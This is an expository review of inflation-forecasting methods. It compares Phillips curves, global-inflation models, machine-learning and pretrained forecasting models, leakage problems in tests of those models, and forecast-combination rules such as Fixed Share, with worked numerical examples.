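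In 2007 Claudio Borio and Andrew Filardo of the Bank for International Settlements reported that measures of global slack added considerable explanatory power to Phillips curves for industrial countries, and that their role had grown since the 1990s. Jane Ihrig and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve challenged this with estimates for 11 industrial countries, in which the effect of the foreign output gap was generally not statistically significant and often had the wrong sign. They also found no good evidence that globalisation had made inflation less sensitive to the domestic gap.

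That dispute was about how well the equations explain past inflation. Forecasters also face the problem that nobody can observe one country's output gap, let alone twenty. In *What Helps Forecast U.S. Inflation?*, Kabukçuoğlu and Martínez-García (2015) forecast US inflation with measures of global slack to test whether globalisation explains the failures of domestic Phillips curves. The results depended heavily on the inflation measure, the horizon and the years used. A measure based on the terms of trade, the price of exports relative to imports, was more reliable. It needs only prices, which are much easier to observe than spare capacity.

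### A common inflation rate

In 2010 Matteo Ciccarelli and Benoît Mojon found that a single common factor accounted for nearly 70 percent of the variance of inflation in 22 rich countries. National inflation rates also tended to return to this global rate. A simple version of their idea is

change in inflation over the next year = −λ × (national inflation − global inflation) + error

If a country's inflation is 6 percent, global inflation is 3 percent and λ is 0.3, the forecast is 6 − 0.3 × (6 − 3) = 5.1 percent. Ciccarelli and Mojon's model forecast inflation one to eight quarters ahead better than the usual benchmarks, across different countries and periods.

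Global inflation works much like the long-run survey in a glide path, providing a level that national inflation returns to. Averaging many countries cancels out disturbances that affect only one of them, such as a tax change or a bad harvest, so the average may show the trend more clearly than any one country's data. The gain in forecast accuracy might therefore come from a better estimate of the trend rather than from a direct effect of foreign prices on domestic ones. Much of the variance that countries share comes from one long episode, the rise of inflation in the 1970s and its fall in the 1980s. The assumption that national inflation returns to the global rate becomes less accurate when countries later adopt different targets or one of them loses control of inflation.

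Inflation abroad can also give early warning of inflation at home, but only in countries where it rises later. Consumer price inflation reached 5 percent in the United States in May 2021 and in the euro area only in December. A European forecaster who watched American prices that summer had some reason to raise the forecast. In the same months, assuming that US inflation would return to the average of other rich countries would have lowered the US forecast just as inflation was about to rise further.

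### Are small open economies different?

Trade variables should help more where imports make up a larger share of spending. If the import share in the exchange rate example were 25 percent, and import prices rose by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in the currency, the typical effect on inflation would be 0.6 points, with everything else unchanged. The exchange rate would then account for about a fifth of the squared forecast error instead of 2 percent. That would easily justify four more coefficients, provided the forecaster sees the currency move before most of its effect reaches consumer prices and the central bank does not offset that effect.

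The evidence is mixed. Pablo Pincheira and Andrés Gatty found in 2016 that adding measures of inflation in other countries improved forecasts of Chilean inflation. One of the successful equations for Pakistan also used commodity prices and the exchange rate. But in Duncan and Martínez-García's test, Phillips curves with foreign influences were generally less accurate than the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast. A flexible exchange rate lets a small country's central bank pursue its own inflation target, which may be why Diron and Mojon's target forecasts did so well in Canada, Norway and Switzerland, all of which trade heavily. Diron and Mojon compared the targets only with univariate forecasts, so a model with the exchange rate might have done even better.

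## Do machine-learning models with many variables beat univariate ones?

Machine-learning methods can use hundreds of variables at once. Before the pandemic, several forecast American inflation better than an AR model did, but most did worse from 2021 to early 2025. Newer models trained on huge collections of other time series have improved inflation forecasts only slightly. Tests of these models are also hard to trust, because the training data may contain the outcomes they are meant to predict.

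### How a model can use hundreds of covariates

*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) tests whether machine learning could have detected the change in inflation in 2021. Its models use four lags of about 128 monthly series, plus eight principal components and their lags, for more than 500 covariates in total. Ordinary regression would have to estimate a coefficient for each covariate from a few hundred months of data. Machine-learning methods avoid much of the resulting estimation error by limiting how strongly the forecast can respond to the data.

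Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, and it shrinks most the combinations of covariates that vary least. Suppose 100 covariates mostly move together, so that three components account for most of their variation. Ridge regression might keep 90 percent of the estimated effect of each of these three components and 2 percent of the effect of each of the other 97. The variance that estimation adds depends on the squares of these shares:

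3 × 0.9² + 97 × 0.02² = 2.47

The 100 covariates then add about as much estimation error as two and a half ordinary coefficients. But if one of the 97 small components matters for inflation, the model gives it almost no weight.

The LASSO keeps only a few covariates. If few of the candidates matter, the variance of its estimation error grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 then raises that variance by only about half (ln 1,000 / ln 100 = 1.5).

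A decision tree sorts past quarters into groups, for example by whether unemployment was above 6 percent and then by whether oil prices were rising. Its forecast is the average inflation that followed in the group to which the current quarter belongs. A single tree is unreliable, because a few unusual quarters can change the groups. A random forest therefore averages hundreds of trees. It grows each from a random sample of the data and considers only a random selection of covariates at each split. If each tree's forecast has variance v and any two trees' forecasts have correlation r, the average of n trees has variance

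rv + (1 − r)v/n

With 500 trees and r = 0.3, the variance of the trees' average is about 0.30v, which is 70 percent less than the variance of a single tree. Selecting variables at random keeps r low because the trees cannot all split on the same few.

Gradient-boosted trees, used in the British study of individual prices, add small trees one at a time until forecasts of data set aside stop improving. Neural networks need even stronger limits. One that Goulet Coulombe tests has three hidden layers of 400 units each, so the connections between these layers alone have 2 × 400 × 400 = 320,000 weights, estimated from about 250 quarters of data. Training switches off a random 20 percent of the units at each step and stops early.

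Researchers usually choose the strength of these limits by cross-validation: they fit the model with several settings on one part of the data and keep the setting that best predicts another part. This controls estimation error but does not help if the relation between the covariates and inflation later changes. Such changes were probably a larger problem than estimation error for Phillips curves after 1984.

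### Random forests before and after 2020

In 2021 Marcelo Medeiros and three co-authors published machine learning's best-known success in forecasting inflation. They forecast monthly US inflation for 1990–2015 from more than 100 economic series. Their random forest was more accurate than a random walk, an AR model and the UC-SV model, so its success did not depend on a weak benchmark.

Later tests were less favourable to random forests. Montes-Galdón describes a 2024 study that confirmed the American result with a larger set of methods, but in Canadian data the random forest had a smaller advantage and boosted trees were more accurate. When the researchers extended the American data to 2022, random forests forecast poorly in 2020–2022.

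Random forests can also rely on much the same information as simpler models. *What does machine learning say about the drivers of inflation?* (2022) applies them to data from 20 advanced economies since 2000 and finds that expected inflation was the most important predictor of CPI inflation, followed by past inflation.

### A test on quarterly American data

Goulet Coulombe's May 2026 test covers both the pre-pandemic years and the inflation surge. He forecast headline CPI inflation one, two and four quarters ahead, using data from 1961 on and a standard database of quarterly economic series. The predictors include four lags of each series, moving averages over two, four and eight quarters, and four principal components. For 37 series that agencies publish late, he used the previous quarter's figure, as a forecaster at the time would have had to.

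The table gives RMSEs relative to an AR model with four lags, or AR(4). The "neural Phillips curve" is a neural network with separate parts for expected inflation, the output gap and commodity prices. Kernel ridge regression compares the current quarter with each past quarter and gives the most similar ones the most influence on the forecast.

| Method | 2007–19, 1 quarter ahead | 2007–19, 2 quarters | 2007–19, 4 quarters | 2021–25, 1 quarter ahead | 2021–25, 2 quarters | 2021–25, 4 quarters |
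|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR model with factors | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Ridge regression | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Boosted trees | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Boosted trees, competing linear steps | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
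| Boosted trees, alternating linear steps | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Neural Phillips curve | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

Five of the nine methods beat the AR(4) at all three horizons in 2007–2019, but none of them did in 2021–2025. Only kernel ridge regression beat the AR(4) at every horizon in the later period, and it had been slightly worse than the AR(4) at one quarter ahead in 2007–2019. Even in 2007–2019, the professional forecasters' median forecast was more accurate than all nine methods at every horizon.

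Goulet Coulombe re-estimated the models only every two years, so the estimates used in 2021 and 2022 probably reflected little or none of the surge. That might explain why most of the models failed, but not why kernel ridge regression succeeded. It may have done so because its forecast tends to return to the average of the training data when the current quarter resembles no earlier one. American consumer prices rose by about 3.7 percent a year between 1961 and 2020, not far below the average of nearly 5 percent from 2021 to early 2025. If this explanation is right, the method succeeded partly because its training data included the high inflation of the 1970s.

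None of the gains over the AR(4) in either period was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test. Some of the gains in the earlier period also depended on a few large errors. One quarter ahead in 2007–2019, the random forest had a 4 percent lower RMSE than the AR(4) but a 4 percent higher mean absolute error.

The AR(4) was also probably easier to beat than the UC-SV model before the pandemic, as the AR model was in Stock and Watson's tests for 2001–2007. If the AR(4)'s RMSE was even 15 percent higher than the UC-SV model's in 2007–2019, a model with an RMSE of 0.87 relative to the AR(4) would only tie with the UC-SV model (1/1.15 = 0.87). Most of the four-quarter results for those years are no better than a tie by this measure.

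After 2021 the AR(4) may have been harder to beat than the UC-SV model, because in Montes-Galdón's comparison an AR model that returns to an average level was more accurate than the UC-SV model. Kernel ridge regression's later gains may therefore be more impressive than they look. The other methods lost to the AR(4), but they might not have lost to the UC-SV model.

### Why trees are inefficient at simple autoregressions

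An AR(4) forecasts inflation from its last four values using only four coefficients and a constant, while a tree has to approximate the same linear relation with steps.

Suppose next quarter's inflation depends linearly on this quarter's, and past values are spread evenly over their range. A tree that divides the range into k equal groups captures 1 − 1/k² of the predictable variation, or 75 percent with two groups and 94 percent with four. This is tolerable for one lag, but if four lags matter and the tree uses four groups for each, it needs 4⁴ = 256 groups, about as many as there have been quarters since 1961.

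Random forests and boosted trees reduce the problem, because different trees can split on different lags, but they still use up data to approximate a straight line. A random forest also cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data. A forest trained on the ten years before 2021 could not have predicted 8 percent inflation, whatever the values of the covariates.

Goulet Coulombe's remedy is to let boosted trees take linear steps as well. The method starts from average inflation and repeats the following procedure:

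1. Draw a random sample of past quarters and calculate the errors that remain.
2. Fit a small tree to those errors.
3. Find the covariate most closely correlated with the errors, from a random selection, and fit a straight line to it.
4. Compare the tree and the line on the quarters left out of the sample, and add a small fraction of the more accurate one to the forecast.

A faster version instead alternates between adding a fixed number of trees and one linear step. In either version, past inflation can enter linearly if that works best, so the forecaster does not have to decide beforehand which relations are linear.

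In simulations with a purely linear relation, 250 observations and a lot of noise, ordinary regression explained 32 percent of the variation in new data, ordinary boosted trees 22 percent, and either version of boosted trees with linear steps 27 percent. With 1,000 observations, ordinary boosted trees did almost as well as the versions with linear steps. The simulations used only six covariates, so ordinary regression had an easier task than it would have with hundreds.

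For actual inflation one quarter ahead, adding competing linear steps cut the relative RMSE of boosted trees from 1.06 to 0.90 in 2007–2019 and from 1.58 to 1.03 in 2021–2025. The steps made little difference four quarters ahead, as expected if recent inflation matters less at longer horizons. Even with the linear steps, boosted trees did not beat the AR(4) after the pandemic, which suggests that the inefficiency of trees was only part of the problem.

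Neural networks can be just as sensitive to design. Chen and Wang forecast monthly CPI inflation in 2020–2024 with small transformers, networks that learn from the data how much weight to give each past observation. The only inputs were inflation, industrial production and an interest rate. Three months ahead, one transformer had an RMSE of 4.67 percentage points at an annual rate. Another, selected from 192 configurations using data from before 2020, had an RMSE of 3.69. A LASSO's was 4.00, so whether a transformer beat it depended on which one was used. Chen and Wang point out that they had seen results for 2020–2024 before they began the search of 192 configurations, so this was not a fresh test.

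### Models trained on other time series

Developers now train large neural networks on time series from many fields, such as electricity use, traffic and retail sales. The networks learn to predict the later part of each series from the earlier part. A forecaster can then give a trained network past inflation figures and get a forecast without fitting any parameters to inflation data. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

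Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three pretrained models on New Zealand's GDP growth, using only past GDP growth as input. They report that the models could match or beat multivariate models in use for the same task. A pretrained model that forecasts inflation from past inflation alone is also univariate. An AR model has to learn its coefficients from perhaps 40 or 200 quarters of inflation, while a pretrained model can draw on patterns in many other series, so long as inflation behaves like some of them.

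Other pretrained models are multivariate because they accept many series at once. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built a small one for economic data, with about one million parameters. They first trained it on roughly ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and outliers. Then, at each forecast date, they trained it further on artificial economic histories. They generated most of these from VARs, factor models and AR models estimated on the data available at that date, and the rest by reshuffling blocks of the data.

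One test compared MACROCAST with an AR(1), a large Bayesian VAR, a factor model and two general-purpose pretrained models, Chronos-2 (120 million parameters) and Moirai2-Small. It used real-time data for 123 monthly American series from August 1999 to December 2024 and left out forecasts for the first half of 2020.

Across a group of 18 series, MACROCAST's median RMSE relative to the AR(1)'s was 0.962 one month ahead, and Chronos-2's was slightly better at 0.953. From three months ahead on, MACROCAST's median was about 0.998, so its accuracy was almost the same as the AR(1)'s. The group includes the headline CPI and PCE deflator, but also clothing prices, producer prices, the price of oil and one series that is not a price, real personal income.

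The ties at longer horizons are weak evidence of how well the models would predict average inflation over a year. Carriero and colleagues forecast changes in monthly inflation, which are almost unpredictable more than a month or two ahead, as in an IMA(1,1) model. All sensible models therefore give nearly the same forecast at those horizons.

Even at one month, part of the gain may come from the weakness of the benchmark. At that horizon, the latest data are from two months before the target month. If monthly inflation followed an IMA(1,1) with θ = 0.65, an AR(1) carried forward two months would predict a small further change that has no basis. Forecasting no change would give a relative RMSE of 0.98, a gain about half as large as MACROCAST's.

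Goulet Coulombe also tested TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables of data instead of time series. It used the economic covariates, unlike the models given only past inflation. Its RMSE for inflation four quarters ahead was 1.12 times the AR(4)'s in 2007–2019 and 1.01 times in 2021–2025.

### When the model has already seen the outcome

Suppose a researcher in 2026 gives a pretrained model inflation data up to 2020 and uses it to forecast inflation in 2021. If the model's training data included the CPI up to 2025, it may have already learned from that series that inflation jumped in 2021. This is a more serious problem than the hindsight in an ordinary pseudo out-of-sample test, where the model's coefficients come only from earlier data.

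Carriero and colleagues distinguish this leak from one caused by data revisions, in which a model has not seen the outcome but has learned from corrected figures that did not exist at the forecast date. For inflation forecasts, revisions matter mainly through covariates such as GDP. MACROCAST avoids both leaks by training only on artificial series and on data available at the time. Its designers acknowledge that Chronos-2's small lead for prices at short horizons could partly reflect its broader training data. Leakage would make the large model look better than it is, so even its modest gain may be overstated.

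The danger is greater with language models, which are trained on news reports and economic commentary as well as numbers. In 2024 Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici found that a language model's inflation forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. A researcher can instruct such a model to use only information from before a certain date, but the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training about later inflation.

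Researchers' hindsight can produce similar results even without a leak in the data. Montes-Galdón mentions a 2024 study by Stoneman and Duca, whose neural network beat the professional forecasters and projected a spike in inflation like that of 2021–2022. By 2024, researchers knew that a good model should predict such a spike, and they could keep adjusting a network until it did.

A language model can also turn text into a covariate for an ordinary statistical model, which then makes the forecast. Fan, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series*, using posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. ChatGPT labelled 20,000 posts. Smaller language models trained on these labels then sorted about 120 million posts and scored the 5.8 million that concerned inflation. Fan and colleagues averaged the scores into a daily index and combined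 it with monthly CPI data and other covariates.

Their forecasts for October 2022 to December 2023 followed the Chinese CPI more closely than those of an AR model or an AR model with unemployment. They call the latter the triangle model, but it has no supply shock terms, so it is a weaker benchmark than Gordon's. The test covers only 15 months, following 45 months of estimation data. The version of ChatGPT that labelled the posts dates from April 2024, after the test period, so its training data could have included information on how prices had moved. This should matter less for scoring posts than for making forecasts.

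Chen and Wang recommend testing pretrained models on outcomes from after their training ended, or on data the developers can show they kept out of training. The first option is slow for year-ahead inflation, because four years after a model's training ends there are only four non-overlapping outcomes to test it on.

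## Can a forecaster tell in advance which kind to trust?

Researchers have found some conditions under which Phillips curves forecast well, but forecasters could not measure some of them at the time, and others were no longer reliable guides after 1984. Averaging several forecasts has been safer than picking one. Rules that adjust to past errors can improve on this a little, but they adjust slowly when each error takes a year to appear.

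### Large unemployment gaps

Stock and Watson plotted the relative accuracy of the triangle model and their unemployment model against the unemployment gap. Both models forecast substantially better than the UC-SV model when the gap was more than about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, but worse when unemployment was near the NAIRU. The change in unemployment over the past year was less closely related to accuracy.

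There is a simple reason to expect such a pattern. As with the output gap, a badly measured unemployment gap helps only if it is larger than the typical mistake in measuring it, and uncertainty about its effect on inflation raises the bar further. Suppose the true gap is g, the NAIRU estimate is typically wrong by m points, and the estimate of the true effect b has a standard error of s. Including the gap then helps when

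b²g² > b²m² + s²(g² + m²)

With b at −0.4, s at 0.2 and m at 1 point, the gap has to be larger than about 1.3 points.

Nobody could have applied Stock and Watson's 1.5-point rule at the time, because they measured the gap with a two-sided filter, which estimates the trend in unemployment at each date using data from before and after it. Later data can change the estimated gap considerably. In Dotsey, Fujita and Stark's *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?* (2017), the real-time gap was well above the final estimate in the late 1970s and below it in the 1990s.

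Each rolling RMSE also includes errors from later quarters, which a forecaster could not have known at the time. Neighbouring points in the plots share most of their errors, so the pattern comes from a handful of booms and slumps. Stock and Watson presented the pattern as a suggestion for further work, not as a forecasting rule.

### Testing whether today's conditions predict the winner

In 2006 Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White published a test that suits this problem. For each forecast, the researcher calculates

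d = squared error of the univariate model − squared error of the Phillips curve

A positive d means that the Phillips curve was more accurate. Older tests check only whether the average of d is zero. Giacomini and White's conditional test also checks whether something known on the forecast date, x, helps to predict d:

d = β₀ + β₁x + error

If β₁ is positive, the Phillips curve does relatively better when x is high, but it may still be the less accurate model. It has the smaller expected error only when β₀ + β₁x is above zero, that is, when x is above −β₀/β₁.

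For example, Dotsey and his co-authors compared a Phillips curve with the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast a year ahead. For x, they used the probability of a downturn from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). They estimated β₀ at −0.679 and β₁ at 0.049. If the survey puts the probability at 5 percent, the expected d is −0.43, which favours the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast. At 30 percent, it is 0.79, which favours the Phillips curve. At 13.9 percent, it is zero and neither is favoured.

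The researcher has to estimate both models on samples of limited length, such as the latest 15 years. Estimation error then never disappears, so the test compares the models as a forecaster would use them, with noisy coefficients. If something forecasters already knew predicts which model will forecast better, both models must be misspecified to some degree, since neither makes full use of that information.

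### Weak economies, before 1984

Dotsey and colleagues forecast headline PCE inflation two to eight quarters ahead from 1969 to 2014, using real-time data and 15-year rolling samples. Their Phillips curve adds an unemployment gap to past changes in inflation. The table gives its RMSE relative to two univariate benchmarks.

| Quarters ahead | Against IMA(1,1), 1969–2014 | Against IMA(1,1), 1984–2014 | Against Atkeson–Ohanian, 1969–2014 | Against Atkeson–Ohanian, 1984–2014 |
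|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.11 |

After 1984 the IMA(1,1) was significantly more accurate than the Phillips curve at all four horizons.

The size of the unemployment gap did not identify the exceptions. After 1984, the Phillips curve did even worse relative to the IMA(1,1) when the gap was large. A year ahead, its mean squared error was 0.19 higher than the IMA(1,1)'s when the gap was within 1.2 points of zero, and 1.13 higher when the gap was further away. The inequality above may explain why. If the true effect of unemployment is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, no gap is large enough to improve the forecast, and a larger gap increases the error. In the rolling samples, the estimated effect was close to zero by about 2000 and later had the wrong sign,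 so high unemployment raised the inflation forecast.

Dotsey and colleagues also tried a Phillips curve with separate coefficients for large and small gaps. Its year-ahead RMSE was 1.16 times the IMA(1,1)'s over the whole period and 1.42 times after 1984. They mention a 2010 study by Jeffrey Fuhrer and Giovanni Olivei in which a similar model beat a naive forecast.

The state of the economy was a better guide than the size of the gap, at least over the whole period. A year ahead, the Phillips curve's mean squared error was 2.64 lower than the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast's in recessions and 0.13 higher in expansions. A forecaster does not know for certain that a recession has begun, but can look up the SPF's downturn probability. The Phillips curve had a smaller expected error than the IMA(1,1) a year ahead when that probability was above 29 percent, and two years ahead when it was above 23 percent.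 The cut-offs against the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast were about half as high.

The Phillips curve had an advantage only in weak economies, so the test did not confirm the other half of Stock and Watson's pattern, that Phillips curves also succeed in strong booms. After 1984, none of the conditions significantly improved the Phillips curve's forecasts relative to the IMA(1,1)'s. A rising unemployment gap still favoured the Phillips curve over the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast, but a forecaster could have done better by using the IMA(1,1).

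Better measurement of the gap would have improved the Phillips curve's forecasts only slightly. Using final instead of real-time gap estimates lowered its year-ahead RMSE from 1.65 to 1.59 points over the whole period, but only from 1.285 to 1.282 after 1984.

These results come from only seven recessions, four before 1984 and three after. At the two-year horizon, much of the gain came from forecasts made in 1975 and around the end of the 1982 recession, when inflation was high and had a long way to fall. A deep recession that begins with high inflation might still favour the Phillips curve, but the United States has not had one since. Forecasters who relied on slack in the meantime could be badly wrong. In June 2010, economists at Goldman Sachs cited a huge output gap and predicted that core inflation would fall close to zero by late 2011. Core CPI inflation was 2.2 percent that year.

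### No recession rule in the euro area

Bańbura and Bobeica found no link between the failures of euro area Phillips curves and recessions or expansions. When they averaged errors over shorter periods, they saw the curves' performance deteriorate markedly during the sovereign debt crisis, when the euro area was in recession. A forecaster who followed the American pattern would have switched to the Phillips curve during that recession, when it was performing badly.

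This evidence is less formal than the American tests. Bańbura and Bobeica compared the dates of good and bad performance but did not test whether a recession indicator predicted which kind of model would forecast better. Their main measure averages errors over 20 quarters, much longer than most recessions, so it could hide a brief advantage.

The failures before the euro and after the debt crisis came when the models misjudged the trend of inflation, so a forecaster might learn more from a run of errors in the same direction than from the state of the economy. If a model has predicted too much inflation for three years, the average level of inflation it assumes is probably too high. But this warning comes late, and it is a reason to correct the trend, which a forecaster can do in either kind of model.

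### Does volatile inflation favour multivariate models?

When inflation barely moves, other economic variables have little to explain, so perhaps multivariate models do better when inflation is volatile. Dotsey and colleagues describe a theory by Pierpaolo Benigno and Luca Ricci that gives another reason to expect this. If workers resist wage cuts, employers hold back pay rises in good times for fear of being stuck with high wages later. This risk is smaller in a steadier economy, which makes the long-run Phillips curve flatter in the model.

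Stock and Watson found only limited support for the idea that Phillips curves forecast better when inflation is changing a lot. The curves did worst when inflation was changing very little, but their best results coincided with large changes only for the GDP deflator. Stock and Watson found a similar pattern when they compared accuracy with the UC-SV model's estimate of volatility. Inflation's volatility was therefore useful mainly for deciding when to avoid Phillips curves.

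The source of the volatility probably matters. Phillips curves gained no advantage when energy prices made inflation volatile in 2001–2007, whereas the shifts in inflation's trend in the 1970s and early 1980s partly reflected economic conditions that a covariate could capture. A forecaster could monitor the UC-SV model's estimate of the trend's volatility. But that estimate rises only after inflation has moved, so it could help in forecasting a disinflation but not the surge before it.

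### Following the recent winner

A forecaster can also ignore the economy and use whichever model has been most accurate recently. Stock and Watson tested this with their activity forecasts and separately with a choice between the UC-SV and triangle models. The table gives RMSEs for year-ahead CPI inflation relative to the UC-SV model's.

| Rule | 1968–76 | 1977–84 | 1985–92 | 1993–2000 | 2001–07 |
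|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best activity model over the last 4 quarters | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Best activity model over the last 8 quarters | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 1.36 |
| Equal-weighted average of activity models | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Average with more weight on accurate models | no result | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| Better of UC-SV and triangle over the last 4 quarters | no result | no result | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

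Choosing the model that had recently forecast best worked well in 1977–1984. Its relative RMSE of 0.74 was about the same as that of the best single activity model, which nobody could have identified beforehand. In all the other periods, the rule was less accurate than a simple average of the same forecasts, and in 2001–2007 its errors were 56 percent larger than the UC-SV model's.

The rule relies on very little evidence. The last four year-ahead errors cover only seven quarters of inflation, not enough for two separate years. With dozens of models to choose from, the one with the smallest recent errors has probably been lucky. The evidence is also old, because those forecasts were made four to seven quarters ago.

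Choosing between only two models was much safer. Switching between the UC-SV and triangle models beat the triangle model in all three periods, but using the UC-SV model throughout would have been slightly better.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have typical errors of 1.0 and 1.1 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If w is the weight on the more accurate forecast, the average squared error of the combination is

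w² × 1.00 + (1 − w)² × 1.21 + 2w(1 − w) × 0.88

where 0.88 is the covariance of the errors (0.8 × 1.0 × 1.1). Equal weights give 0.993. The best possible weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.73, which gives 0.968. Even perfect knowledge of the weights would therefore cut the RMSE by only about 1 percent.

The forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. By the earlier formula for estimation error, estimating one coefficient adds about 0.968/T to the squared error, where T is the number of separate observations. Ten years provide only ten separate year-ahead errors, so the expected squared error with an estimated weight is about 1.06, worse than with equal weights. The forecaster needs about 40 years of data before an estimated weight does better than equal weights, and by then the models' relative accuracy has probably changed.

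Stock and Watson had too many forecasts to estimate the best weights by regression, so they used simpler formulas. One made each weight inversely proportional to the model's average squared error over the previous ten years, with recent errors counting more. In the two-forecast example, this would give the better forecast a weight of only about 0.55, which helps explain why the weighted and equal-weighted averages in the table are almost the same.

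Averaging forecasts cannot remove errors that they all share. If many equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them cuts the RMSE by at most about 5 percent, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. Phillips curves with different activity measures tended to fail at the same times, so averaging them did not make them competitive with the UC-SV model after 1993. Averaging is more useful when the forecasts fail for different reasons. Bańbura and Bobeica averaged 36 variants of their Phillips curve and gained most in the periods when the basic model did badly. No modelling choice was consistently best across the variants, so a forecaster could not have known which to keep.

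### The Fixed Share rule

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* combines its British forecasts with the Fixed Share rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998. The weights start equal and change whenever a new inflation figure arrives. The update has four steps:

1. Take 2 percent of the total weight and divide it equally among the forecasts.
2. Multiply each forecast's weight by exp(−0.5 × its absolute error), so that larger errors reduce the weight more.
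3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. For a new forecast h months ahead, repeat the 2 percent redistribution h times, because the forecasts may change places before the outcome is known.

Suppose a univariate model has a weight of 0.8 and a price model has a weight of 0.2. For the latest month, the univariate model's forecast was wrong by 0.6 percentage points and the price model's by 0.2.

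| | Univariate | Price model |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| After redistribution | 0.794 | 0.206 |
| Multiplied by exp(−0.5 × error) | 0.588 | 0.186 |
| Rescaled | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| Weight in a new 12-month-ahead forecast | 0.704 | 0.296 |

If the new 12-month-ahead forecasts of monthly inflation are 0.5 percent from the univariate model and 0.2 percent from the price model, the combined forecast is 0.41 percent.

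Redistributing weight keeps every forecast in use. Without it, a model that did badly for ten years could end up with almost no weight, which would take years to recover even if the model had become the best.

The researchers combined three forecasts: the univariate one, one based on individual prices and one based on 36 economic series. In the calm years of 2015–2019, the combination's mean absolute error was on average 1.2 percent larger than the univariate model's, and at most 9 percent larger at any horizon. In 2020–2024 it was smaller at all 24 horizons, by 16 percent on average. The average reduction was about 13 percent without the four longest horizons, where the univariate model was unusually inaccurate.

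Most of the gain from combining forecasts did not require data on individual prices. Adding the price model to a combination of the other two lowered the post-2020 error by only 2.9 percent on average, although the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Combining separate forecasts also worked better than giving all the data to one machine-learning model. The single model's errors were about 20 percent larger than the combination's before 2020 and 4 percent larger afterwards, probably because it had too many predictors for so few months of data.

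The test contains some hindsight. The researchers used statistical tests on data up to 2024 to choose which forecasts to include, so a forecaster in 2019 would not have had the evidence for including the price model. The 2 percent redistribution also suits a sample in which the best forecast changes about four times. Fine-tuning the speed of adjustment is less likely to explain the results, since a version that reselected this speed every month was almost as accurate.

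### The cost of waiting a year for errors

Suppose the price model in the example becomes the better one, with the same errors of 0.2 and 0.6 points every month from January 2023. The Fixed Share rule gives it the larger weight after seven months of these errors, in July. The switch first benefits the forecast for August 2023 if the forecaster is predicting one month ahead, a delay of 7 months, and the forecast for July 2024 if the forecaster is predicting 12 months ahead, a delay of 18 months. At the longer horizon, if the price model stays better for less than 18 months, its advantage ends before the rule can make full use of it.

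A mathematical guarantee for the rule shows the same cost. Researchers measure its regret, which is its total absolute error minus that of the best sequence of forecasts, chosen with hindsight. If η is the speed of adjustment (0.5 in the example), n the number of months and K the number of forecasts, the limit on regret is proportional to

ηnh + ln(Kn)/η

A higher speed makes the rule overreact to chance errors. The higher speed does more damage when errors arrive late, because h multiplies the first term. With the best η, the limit grows with the square root of h, so it is about 3.5 times as high for forecasts 12 months ahead as for one month ahead. Actual losses can be much smaller than this worst-case limit.

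The British weights moved slowly at the one-year horizon. After 2020 the price model's average weight rose from 0.21 to 0.41 for forecasts six months ahead, but only from 0.32 to 0.36 for forecasts 12 months ahead. The combination improved on the univariate model by 18 percent at six months and 3 percent at 12, its smallest gain at any horizon. The slow adjustment of the weights can explain only part of that difference, because the gains at 11 and 13 months were 16 and 12 percent. The univariate model also happened to be unusually accurate at exactly 12 months.
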